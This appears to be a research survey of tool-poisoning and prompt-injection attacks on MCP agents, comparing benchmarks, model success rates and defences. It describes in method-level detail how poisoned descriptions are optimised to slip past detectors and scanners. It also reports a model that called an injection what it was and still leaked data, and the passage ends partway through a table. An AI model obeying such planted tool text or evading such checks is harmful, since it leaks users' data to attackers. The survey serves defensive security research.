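The agent never called the fact tool, and the trusted WhatsApp server worked as designed. WhatsApp's encryption also worked, but it only protects a message on its way to the recipient and does not verify that the recipient is the right one. According to Invariant Labs, isolating the malicious server would have made no difference. The demonstrated attack requires the user to send a message after the agent has read the chats, and it can leak only what is in the context at that time. Reading chats and then sending a message is normal use for an assistant meant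 to read and answer messages.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions, and the agent read it while listing the chats and leaked the user's contacts. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The researchers had to adapt the text to resemble the end of one record in the list, and they found the attack slightly harder than the version with a poisoned description. They suggest that models may give tool output less authority than tool descriptions, which agrees with the ranking OpenAI trained into its gpt-oss models.

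Li and Gao, by contrast, found that instructions in a tool's error messages succeeded more often than instructions in its description. The two findings may be compatible, since an error message comes in response to a call the model has just made and seems to explain how to fix it, while a stranger's message in a list of chats has no obvious connection to the task. But neither experiment isolates this difference, and Li and Gao ran each combination only five times.

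### Searching for effective descriptions automatically

The descriptions in these early demonstrations were written by hand and rather crude, with capital letters, warnings of crashes and tags that marked the text as important. Researchers have since automated the work with programs that write many candidate descriptions, test them on a stand-in for the victim's agent, and use the results to write better ones.

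*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, an early method of this kind. It targets agents with so many tools that a search program first shortlists a few relevant ones for the model to choose from. A malicious tool has to pass both steps, so ToolHijacker builds the tool's description from two parts. One part resembles requests users are likely to make, which brings the tool to the top of the search results. The other part makes the model choose it from the shortlist.

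ToolHijacker's attacker cannot see the victim's requests, tools, search program or model, so the method optimises the description on a "shadow" copy of the system, with invented requests and substitutes for the other components. This works because different models respond to similar wording, so a description that succeeds on the copy often succeeds on the real system. *ToolTweak* (2025), which presents another attack on tool selection, compares such methods to jailbreaks, since both steer a model towards producing particular words, which in tool selection are the name of the attacker's tool.

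MCP-ITP applies the idea to implicit poisoning and adds a detector to the search. One model writes five versions of the poisoned description, a second, the detector, judges whether each looks malicious, and a third simulates the victim's agent on a set of test requests. A version earns one point each time the agent calls the legitimate tool that the attacker wants to misuse, and half a point each time it calls the poisoned tool instead. If the detector flags a version as malicious, that version loses points equal to half the number of test requests. The best version goes into the next round, together with the detector's reasons for any flag. By default, the search ends after three rounds.

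Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, aim for text that reads like an honest description. Their program starts with paraphrases of a real tool's description and has a stand-in agent choose between the malicious tool, the original and several others. The program then gives the results to the model that writes the descriptions, along with a measure of how natural each version is, based on how easily a small language model can predict its words. It prompts the writing model for bolder rewrites until a version wins, and for small refinements after that.

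The attack requires few resources. Dai and colleagues used two openly available models, and the search took about four and a half minutes per task on average. The resulting descriptions also worked on GPT-5, which was not used in the search. The researchers also asked people to rank six descriptions by how suspicious they seemed. The optimised description ranked almost the same as the honest one, while ToolHijacker's, which included phrases such as an order to always select the tool, ranked among the most suspicious.

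Automated search weakens any defence that relies on known wording. A filter for phrases such as "important" or "do not tell the user" catches descriptions that resemble earlier attacks, but an attacker who includes that filter in the search can keep only the versions the filter misses. If the defender adds new phrases, the attacker can easily run the search again.

An attack on tool selection may contain no malicious phrase to find. A malicious database tool can be described as a reliable choice for managing records, and an honest company might describe its own tool the same way. The tools differ in what their code does with the data, and the descriptions contain no evidence of that. Implicit poisoning gives the defender slightly more evidence, because the text still has to connect one tool's description to the use of another.

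### A taxonomy by entry point

As the variants multiplied, researchers gave them overlapping names. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace combined several earlier lists into a taxonomy of 25 classes. They put two attacks in separate classes if the attacks differ in root cause or in entry point, the part of the protocol through which the attacker's text arrives. For example, a description can contain an instruction in a simple code that the model has to decode, or one written in characters that are invisible on screen. Both have the same entry point, but they are separate classes because they exploit different weaknesses.

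Attackers can insert text in two phases. The first is discovery, when the host fetches the tool list. The attacker's text can arrive in descriptions, schemas, annotations or newly registered tools, so it is in the context before the agent starts the user's task. Most of the attacks described so far belong to this phase.

During execution, the text arrives in tool results, notifications, streamed pieces of a response or stored conversation memory. In Kosman's example, a weather tool has a clean description and harmless code, but gets its data from an outside service that the attacker controls. The service returns a fake error message in which the attacker claims that the request must include the contents of a private file. The model reads the file and tries again, and this time the service returns the weather. Nobody could discover this attack by inspecting the tool before use.

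The taxonomy is useful for checking which entry points a defence covers, but less reliable as a record of who discovered each attack or what researchers have tested. Shaikh and Montaruli list attacks with a trigger condition among seven classes that they consider entirely new, although Trail of Bits had described such an attack in April 2025. Their tests cover 23 of the 25 classes, and 26 of the 45 test scenarios concern the description field. For some classes, such as streamed responses and notifications, the test consists of a description that mentions the mechanism and does not exercise the mechanism itself.

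### Tools offered by websites

The same weakness appears wherever a model reads tool definitions written by someone else. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent in the user's browser. For example, an online shop could provide a checkout tool so the agent would not have to find and click the right buttons. As of August 2026, the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture, privacy and security groups were reviewing the proposal (W3C, 2026).

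WebMCP's developers have known about tool poisoning from early on. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a Microsoft employee's presentation to the standards group, lists tool descriptions as a way to inject prompts. Guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that a website's tool names, parameters and descriptions may contain hidden instructions, and that an agent in the browser can act within the user's logged-in session.

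WebMCP also lets attackers reach an agent through third-party scripts. An MCP user decides which servers to connect, but a web page usually loads scripts from several other companies, for advertising or statistics, and any of these scripts can register tools on the page. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks by malicious scripts on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four tasks, from searching articles to updating a graphics driver.

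In one group of attacks, the script removed a legitimate tool and registered its own under the same name, or claimed the name first, so the agent had no legitimate version to choose. These attacks nearly always worked if the script acted before the agent first called the tool, but they usually prevented the agent from finishing the task, which might alert the user. In the other group, the script left the legitimate tools in place and added its own, described as a required step. Fewer of these attacks succeeded, but the agent completed most of the tasks, so a user would have had less reason for suspicion.

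The researchers also tested individual fields. None of the three models called an added tool when its description was neutral. When the script labelled the same tool as read-only, all three called it in most runs, even though the label is only the tool author's own claim.

A malicious script on a web page can read what the page displays and send it elsewhere even without an agent. An agent also gives the script access to information from outside the page. Huang's presentation assumes that a browser agent may know the user's browsing history and payment details and may carry context from one website to another. The script could therefore use a poisoned tool to get information that the browser would otherwise keep from it.

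## How often do poisoned descriptions work?

Published success rates for poisoned tool descriptions run from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the attack, and what the researchers counted as a success. Success can mean that the model wrote a harmful tool call, that the call ran, or that stolen data reached the attacker. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of valid trials. Researchers generally exclude trials as invalid if the model's output was unusable or the software failed.

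### The first benchmarks

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning. They took 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools in total, used language models to write poisoned tools for them, and checked the output by hand. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. In each trial, the agent's system prompt listed a server's legitimate tools and one poisoned tool, and the user made a routine request, such as creating a file.

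An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's instruction. The researchers recorded these calls but did not run them. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because it would be less stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so a failed attack did not always mean that the model had ignored the poisoned tool.

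The researchers tested 16 models and ran four of them both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), which made 20 agents in total. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Few attacks failed because the model recognised them. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model more often simply carried on with the user's request.

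Attacks meant to change the arguments of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked in 46.7% of trials on average. Attacks meant to make the agent call an unrelated tool worked in an average of 36.7% of trials when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's stated purpose, and 26.7% when the poisoned tool was described as a background check.

A bare instruction almost never worked. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the descriptions written for MCPTox. The researchers attribute the difference to the older texts naming only the malicious action. An effective description also needs to specify when to perform it and give a plausible reason for it.

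Later in 2025, Zhang and colleagues went further in MCP Security Bench by running the tools and then checking the agent's workspace, for example to see whether a sensitive file had changed. The benchmark, which also appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, combines 65 user tasks, 6 attack tasks and 405 malicious tools into 2,000 attack instances of 12 types.

Across ten models, the average success rate was 40.35%, but this is a poor measure of how well poisoned descriptions work, because most of the 12 attack types work through a tool's parameters or results, or combine several methods. The most successful type, at 76.5%, used an unnecessary parameter, such as the name of the language model. An instruction in the description alone succeeded in 20.21% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 66.89% for Claude Sonnet 4. This average may be lower than MCPTox's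 because the benchmark's example of such an instruction, much like the InjecAgent texts, gives no reason or condition.

The position of an instruction can greatly affect whether a model follows it. GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions in 48.85% of cases, but the rate was 0.33% when a tool's result impersonated the user and 1.31% when it reported a false error. The rate for instructions in retrieved documents was 30%, so GPT-5's resistance did not extend to all outside text.

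### Automated attacks and a borrowed figure

In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested MCP-ITP, their program for rewriting poisoned descriptions, on the 548 MCPTox cases in which a poisoned tool is disguised as a background check. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the legitimate tool that the attacker wanted to misuse. The rewritten descriptions succeeded more often than the handmade ones in all 12 model settings, by more than 10 percentage points in eight of them. The success rate rose from 44.8% to 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3, but by less than two points on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

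The highest rate, 84.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, is less certain than the others. Li and colleagues report a rate of 48.2% for the handmade descriptions on that model, but Wang and colleagues had measured between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack. The two papers roughly agree on most of the other models. Li and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

Another figure from that month, 78.3% for an agent with five connected servers, has been attributed to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks. The same figure for the same number of servers appears in *Breaking the Protocol*, a preprint by two other researchers, Maloyan and Namiot (2026). They gave an attacker control of one server and found that the success rate rose from 47.8% when it was the only server to 78.3% when there were five. This supports the view that connections add risk, but it doesn't measure how often poisoned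 descriptions work, because the malicious text was in documents, tool results and requests from the server to the model. They also tested only three older models.

### The cross-framework study

Shaikh and Montaruli tested whether the software around a model offers any protection. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a code library that fetches the tool definitions, passes them to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The researchers compared 11 frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, and used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework as a twelfth configuration. They planned 9,720 trials, combining each configuration with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, and ran them from 22 to 24 July 2026.

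In each trial, the agent had access to a legitimate server, with tools for reading, writing and listing files and for sending web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned definitions. The researchers planted a file with a secret marker in the agent's workspace and set up a "canary" server, which stood in for the attacker's computer and logged every request it received. They then gave the agent a harmless task.

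They counted an attack as successful if the canary received a request or if the agent made a tool call that contained the attacker's address or the secret, or that read the planted file. They excluded 237 trials that ended in errors and 268 that they had skipped, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5. The main results are:

```
Valid trials:                  9,720 - 237 - 268 = 9,215
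Successful by any evidence:    2,113 / 9,215     = 22.9%
Request reached the canary:      742 / 9,215     =  8.1%
Canary received the secret:      255 / 9,215     =  2.8%
```

The 2.8% figure is a minimum, because many scenarios could not produce that proof. In 1,067 of the successful trials, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. A real attacker's server could have forwarded the data, but the test server only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. The 22.9% figure is too high as an estimate of theft, because it includes 290 trials in which the agent read the planted file without sending anything and 487 in which a request reached the canary without the secret.

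When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of individual trials had the same outcome. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

#### Differences between models

The choice of model made by far the largest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
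| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
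| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason, whereas refusals were rare in MCPTox. The most vulnerable models, such as Amazon Nova Pro, complied and showed no sign of recognising the attack.

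In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the poisoned text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A monitor that only looks for such warnings in a model's answer could therefore record a successful attack as a refusal.

Most of the errors for Claude Fable 5 came from the provider's content filter, which blocked the request before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these trials. The model's rate would reach 13.5% if all of them counted as successful attacks, but a blocked request is closer to a failed attack.

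#### Differences between frameworks

Poisoned descriptions succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations. One of the nine was OpenAI's interface without a framework, at 25.3%, so the other eight gave no clear protection compared with using no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found no intentional defence against poisoned descriptions.

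Two frameworks had lower rates for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not allow two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious tool copied a legitimate tool's name, so 250 attacks failed before the model received anything. Without those trials, the rate would be 25.0% (123 of 492), in line with the other frameworks.

AG2's rate was only 4.6%. The model still wrote the call, but AG2's software for carrying out calls rarely completed the outgoing request that the attacker wanted. Han (2026) argues in *Weighing the Envelope* that a single success rate doesn't show whether the model refused an attack or the software happened to stop it. The same attacks could succeed if a developer changed how AG2 carries out calls.

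Smolagents had the highest rate of any framework, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to this format.

The other nine configurations had similar average attack success rates, but the averages hide differences for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine, and the median model's by 10.2. The researchers also had to add their own code to five frameworks that failed or dropped a tool when two tools had the same name. Because this code always kept the malicious tool, some of those frameworks might have stopped more attacks without it, though possibly by failing to work at all.

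#### Differences between attacks

Attacks through a tool's parameters had the highest success rate of any class, 51.9%. Instructions in descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time, but this broad class covered most of the scenarios and so accounted for 1,460 of the 2,113 successes. Text hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 trials.

Descriptions that switched to Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of trials. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that models' safety training is weaker in languages other than English. The result fits that explanation, but the compliance claim could also have contributed. A proper test would compare these results with the same claim made in English.

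### Why the studies disagree

Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox, 66.7% with MCP-ITP and 3.6% in the cross-framework study. The tests used different attacks and also required different things of the model. In the first two, the model only had to write a harmful call. In the third, a framework had to recognise the call and carry it out, often after another call to read the secret.

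A model that cannot complete such a sequence looks safe even if it would follow the attacker's instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed the same tasks without an attack, so they cannot distinguish resistance from a failure to use the tools. DeepSeek-R1's rate did not change across the nine similar configurations, and neither did Gemma 3's. This would be surprising if the models were responding to the content of each description, but expected if they seldom made working tool calls. The same doubt hardly applies to Claude Opus 4.8, because its refusals were recorded.

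Measured success rates also depend on which user requests a benchmark includes. An attacker who wants to change a file path has an easier task if the user asks for "the project report" than if the user gives the exact path, because the description only has to supply a missing value rather than override the user's. Many requests in MCPTox contain exact values, but those in MCP Security Bench usually do not.

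Finally, some models may resist known attacks because they saw similar examples in training. Shaikh and Montaruli, who based their scenarios on published techniques, acknowledge that this could raise a model's score. The MCPTox results may show this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 47.7% of the instructions to change a call's arguments when they were in plain text, but only 6.4% when the same instructions followed a tag marking them as important, a well-known feature of earlier attacks. For most other models, the tag made little difference or helped the attacker. If Claude had learned to distrust the tag, that would protect it only from attacks that include it.

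### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, where turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate by between 22 and 35 percentage points for all four sizes. The model and the attacks were otherwise the same, which leaves few other explanations.

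The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, the attack success rate was 41.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. The two larger models were more vulnerable than the two smaller ones, but the rate did not rise steadily with size.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern and called it an inverse scaling law. In their benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the largest share of user tasks under attack, 86.37%, and had the highest average attack success rate, 60.94%. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 34.10% of the tasks and had an average attack success rate of 19.74%. But highly capable models in 2025 still differed widely in how well they resisted attacks. GPT-5 completed 84.33% of the tasks, almost as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, and had a much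 lower average attack success rate, 37.17%.

*When the Manual Lies* (May 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. The five most capable models it tested carried out the attacker's instruction in more than 89% of cases, and GPT-4o did so almost every time. The paper calls this a "Paradox of Capability" and reports that weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because they could not complete a command with several steps. However, GPT-4o, the paper's example of a top model, dates from 2024.

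The July 2026 results show that the claim does not hold in general. In the same scenarios, Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, all had rates below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 12.5% and 14.5%. The French company Mistral's models showed the opposite trend, with Mistral Large 3 at 43.7%, about twice the rate of its predecessor, Mistral Large 2, and higher than that of the much smaller Ministral 3 14B.

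Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the difference mainly to how much each company invests in safety training, although they did not examine that training directly. Their explanation also fits the earlier results. A more capable model can understand and carry out more of the attacks, so attacks succeed more often unless the developer also trains it to recognise who is entitled to give it instructions. Most models from 2024 and early 2025 apparently had too little of this training.

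Lee and colleagues' test of malicious scripts on websites also suggests some improvement. They compared two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For attacks that relied on the wording of a description, the average success rate against the newer models was 13 to 18 percentage points lower in three cases and unchanged in two. Individual models did not always follow the average. One attack, for example, worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30% of trials and on Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%. Attacks that left the model no honest tool to choose still had a success rate at or near 100%.

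### Attackers who adapt

The cross-framework study tested every model on the same 45 scenarios. A low attack success rate shows that a model resists the poisoned descriptions in those scenarios, but an attacker who keeps rewriting the description might succeed more often. Repeating a failed description unchanged would probably achieve little, since most outcomes were the same in the second run.

Even a low average success rate could matter if a malicious description reaches many requests. At a rate of 0.4%, an attacker could expect about 40 successes in 10,000 requests. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because the average combines scenarios that never worked with others that worked repeatedly.

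Tests of adaptive attacks have produced much higher rates. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), Dai and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to optimise tool descriptions. When that model had ten tools to choose from, it chose the tool with the optimised description over honest ones in about 88% of trials. On other models, the rate averaged 81.91% and was highest on GPT-5, at 92.13%. With 20 tools, the rate on Llama fell to about 80%.

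Unlike the theft rates above, these percentages measure only how often the agent selected the attacker's tool. The researchers built no harmful tools. An agent choosing at random between the two tools would have selected the attacker's half the time. The result still matters because the selected tool receives the user's data.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) presents GRAFT, an adaptive attack program that makes an agent call a chosen tool with an argument the attacker has selected, such as the path of a private file. GRAFT finds the words in an honest description that relate to the argument and rewrites them to include the attacker's value. It then tests the new description on sample requests. If the agent keeps the user's value, GRAFT strengthens the wording, and if the agent produces only an approximation of the attacker's value, GRAFT states that value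 more exactly.

The researchers drew 109 tasks from three existing benchmarks and tested the finished descriptions on requests that GRAFT had not used. They counted an attack as successful only if it also got past five detectors. The average success rate across six models was 93.8% on tasks from MCP Security Bench, 81.5% on tasks from MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8% on tasks from MCPTox. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the rates were 100%, 77.8% and 62.7%. The 93.8% average is probably based on only 16 tasks, since the rates it averages are all multiples of one sixteenth.

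Most of the traditional fixed-wording attacks scored 0% in the same comparison, but only because the detectors caught them. Without detectors, two of them succeeded in 75.0% and 81.2% of cases in one test on the MCP Security Bench tasks. Adaptive wording therefore did more to hide the attack there than to make it persuasive. GRAFT found wording that was both inconspicuous and effective, which takes more than softer language. When the researchers rephrased one of the fixed attacks to sound less forceful, its success rate fell from 88% to 15.5%.

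An attacker who optimises an attack on practice requests can also overestimate how well it will work. AttackMove, a rival program in the comparison, succeeded on 81.9% to 100% of its practice requests but did substantially worse on new ones. A high success rate on practice requests may therefore overstate the danger to real users, whose requests the attacker cannot see in advance.

GRAFT also had success rates of 56.0% to 100% on two versions of Llama specially trained to resist prompt injection, close to its rates on the ordinary Llama models. This is the clearest evidence that training against known injections does not necessarily protect a model from new ones. It does not show how well the most resistant models would do, because neither the two studies of late 2026 nor the earlier test of MCP-ITP included Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5.

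## Can poisoned or altered descriptions be caught, and whose job is it?

Software can catch some poisoned tool descriptions before they do harm, but every published check misses some attacks. A check may cover a description's wording, its later changes, its publisher, the tool's code or the model's internal state, and an attacker can often put the attack somewhere the check doesn't cover. Most of these checks could run in the software that passes descriptions to the model, but several developers of that software have said the checks are someone else's responsibility.

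### Scanning the text

A scanner searches tool definitions for suspicious text when the host first receives them. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three rules, which need no language model and add almost no delay. It flags a description that is longer than 500 characters, contains encoded text, or contains an instruction pattern, such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address. They ran it on the 45 attack scenarios from their cross-framework study and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, including GitHub's.

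| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Over 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The length rule caught nothing that the instruction rule had missed. The encoding rule looked for Base64 and hexadecimal, but the attacks used ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. In some of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, the attacker's text was outside the description, for example in a tool's result. In others, the instruction was phrased as a policy, hidden in invisible characters or written in another language. Some of the most successful attacks in the main study used Chinese or German, and the scanner missed them.

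Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned a related tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". Honest developers need such sentences to help the model choose the right tool, and an attacker's reference to another tool can look the same.

A false-alarm rate of 7.2% may seem low, but harmless tools probably far outnumber poisoned ones. If *r* is the share of tools that are poisoned, *d* the share of poisoned tools that the scanner flags and *f* the share of harmless tools that it flags, then:

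```
share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)
```

Suppose a company scans 10,000 tools, of which 1% (an invented figure) are poisoned, and the scanner does as well as it did in the test.

```
Poisoned tools flagged:     100 × 0.444  =   44
Harmless tools flagged:   9,900 × 0.072  =  713
Share of real alarms:        44 / 757    =  5.8%
```

About 94% of the alarms would be false, and the scanner would still miss 56 poisoned tools. If only one tool in 1,000 were poisoned, 0.6% of the alarms would be real. A scanner is still an easy way to stop the crudest attacks, but a host that blocked every flagged tool would mostly block tools that weren't poisoned.

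### Pinning an approved definition

Pinning doesn't require any judgement about wording. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Even a small change to the text produces a different code. The host stores the code for the definition that the user approved and compares it with the code for each definition it receives later:

```
First connection:   h0 = hash(name, description, inputSchema)
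                    the user approves the tool; the host stores h0
Each later fetch:   h1 = hash(name, description, inputSchema)
                    h1 = h0:  give the definition to the model
                    h1 ≠ h0:  withhold the tool and ask the user again
```

Pinning catches a rug pull even when the new text looks harmless. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a host with pinning would have withheld the random-fact tool as soon as its description changed. The hash has to cover both the schema and the description, because an attacker can put instructions in either.

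Pinning cannot catch a description that was malicious when the user approved it. It also misses changes in the tool's code or results if the definition stays the same. Legitimate updates change the hash too, so users have to review each one and may start approving them without reading. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance written by staff of Google, IBM, Anthropic and other companies, lists this approval fatigue among the threats to MCP.

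The coalition also recommends pinning software packages by their hash instead of accepting any version within a range. This stops a local server from updating itself unnoticed, but a description that the program generates when it starts can still change. Users have no package to pin when the server runs on someone else's computer.

Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the 12 configurations they examined compared a server's current tool list with an earlier one. All 12 requested the list at most once per session, so pinning would work only if the host kept the hashes between sessions.

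### Signatures and registries

A hash can show that a definition has changed, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that uses digital signatures to identify the publisher. The publisher signs a definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

In ETDI (the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), the signed definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client first verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the version is new, or the content has changed under the same version number, the client asks the user to approve the tool again.

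The signature mainly prevents impersonation, which Bhatt and colleagues call "tool poisoning". An attacker can copy the name and description of a well-known company's document scanner but cannot produce the company's signature. However, a malicious publisher can use its own key to sign a description containing hidden instructions, and the signature will be valid.

ETDI also gives only partial protection against rug pulls. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool keeps its version number while its provider changes the code to search the user's documents for financial information. If the signed definition stays the same, the signature and the hash still match. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's programming interface to the definition, but the provider could change the code without changing the interface. They present a prototype but don't report how many attacks it stops.

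*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a validly signed tool can still leak data. The tool read text from scanned documents, but its hidden code kept documents from earlier calls and added them to the next request to a text-recognition service that the tool was allowed to use. The researchers ran it under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta that restricts the files and addresses a server can reach. In its strictest configuration, the system blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in all three trials, but the hidden documents got out through the permitted service in all three. The researchers' own defence verifies the signature but does not trust code just because it is signed. It gives each copy of the tool only the data that its destination is allowed to see.

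A registry is a catalogue where users and hosts can find servers. The MCP project introduced a preview of its own, the MCP Registry, in September 2025. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a registry can only evaluate a server's static metadata at submission, while malicious behaviour may begin only when the server is in use. So a listing does not prove that a server is safe. A company can set a higher standard in its own registry by listing only servers its staff have reviewed.

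*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish an attestation document at a standard web address and that the host verify it before connecting. Under the proposal, admitting a server does not by itself give permission to use its tools, and the host must refuse calls to any tool that is not on its list for that server. When the proposal appeared in May 2026, public servers did not publish such documents, so hosts had to rely on a locally signed manifest.

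### Comparing the description with the code

Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, detect poisoned descriptions by checking them against the tool's code. A language model first reads the code and summarises what it does, without relying on the description. In response to a second prompt, the model compares the description with this summary and flags any action or requirement that the code does not support, such as a description that requires a private file for a tool that only adds two numbers.

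The researchers tested the method on 503 tools, 377 with injected instructions in their descriptions and 126 without. The method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly with Qwen3-14B, the best of five models. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. These two rates are approximate because the paper's error analysis lists 16 missed attacks and 15 false alarms, which would be 4.2% and 11.9%.

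Detectors that read only the descriptions did much worse on these tools. One, PromptArmor, missed 60.7% of the poisoned descriptions, while another caught them all but also flagged 91.3% of the harmless ones. For comparison, a program that flagged every tool would have had an overall accuracy of about 75%.

False alarms would again be the main problem in practice. If 100 of 10,000 tools were poisoned, the method would correctly flag about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 1,257 others. Real use might produce fewer false alarms, because 14 of the 15 in the error analysis involved simplified benchmark code that did less than its description promised. Finished software should have fewer such gaps.

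The method requires source code, which the operator of a remote server usually doesn't provide. It also assumes that the code can be trusted. An attacker who writes both the description and the code could add misleading comments to the code, or make the code match a harmful description, which the method would then accept. The researchers did not test the opposite mismatch, in which the description is harmless but the code secretly copies data. In two cases, instructions injected into the description disrupted the checking model so much that it did not return a usable verdict.

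### Looking at the model's attention

A poisoned description can also leave evidence in the model's attention, which links the tokens in its context. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this evidence. When a model writes an ordinary tool call, it attends mostly to the user's request and the description of the tool it is calling. When an attack misuses a legitimate tool, the model also attends strongly to the description of a tool it is not calling.

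MindGuard first discards tokens that attract attention whatever the text is about. For each piece of text in the context, it then squares the attention scores that link it to the call and adds them up, so that a few strong links count for more than many weak ones. It does this separately for the name of the called tool and for the arguments, since an attacker may change only one of them. Finally, it calculates a ratio for each tool that the model did not call:

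```
                      influence of the uncalled tool's description
ratio = ----------------------------------------------------------------------
        influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description
```

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard raises an alarm and names the uncalled tool as the source. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and in an email call the request has an influence of 0.15, the email tool's description 0.20 and an unrelated addition tool's description 0.45. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.35, or about 1.3, so MindGuard stops the call. With influences of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05, the ratio would be about 0.06 and the call would go through. (These influences are invented.)

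Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on attacks from the MCPTox benchmark, using small open-weight models. The threshold determines how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms, poisoned description present but without effect | False alarms, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
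| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
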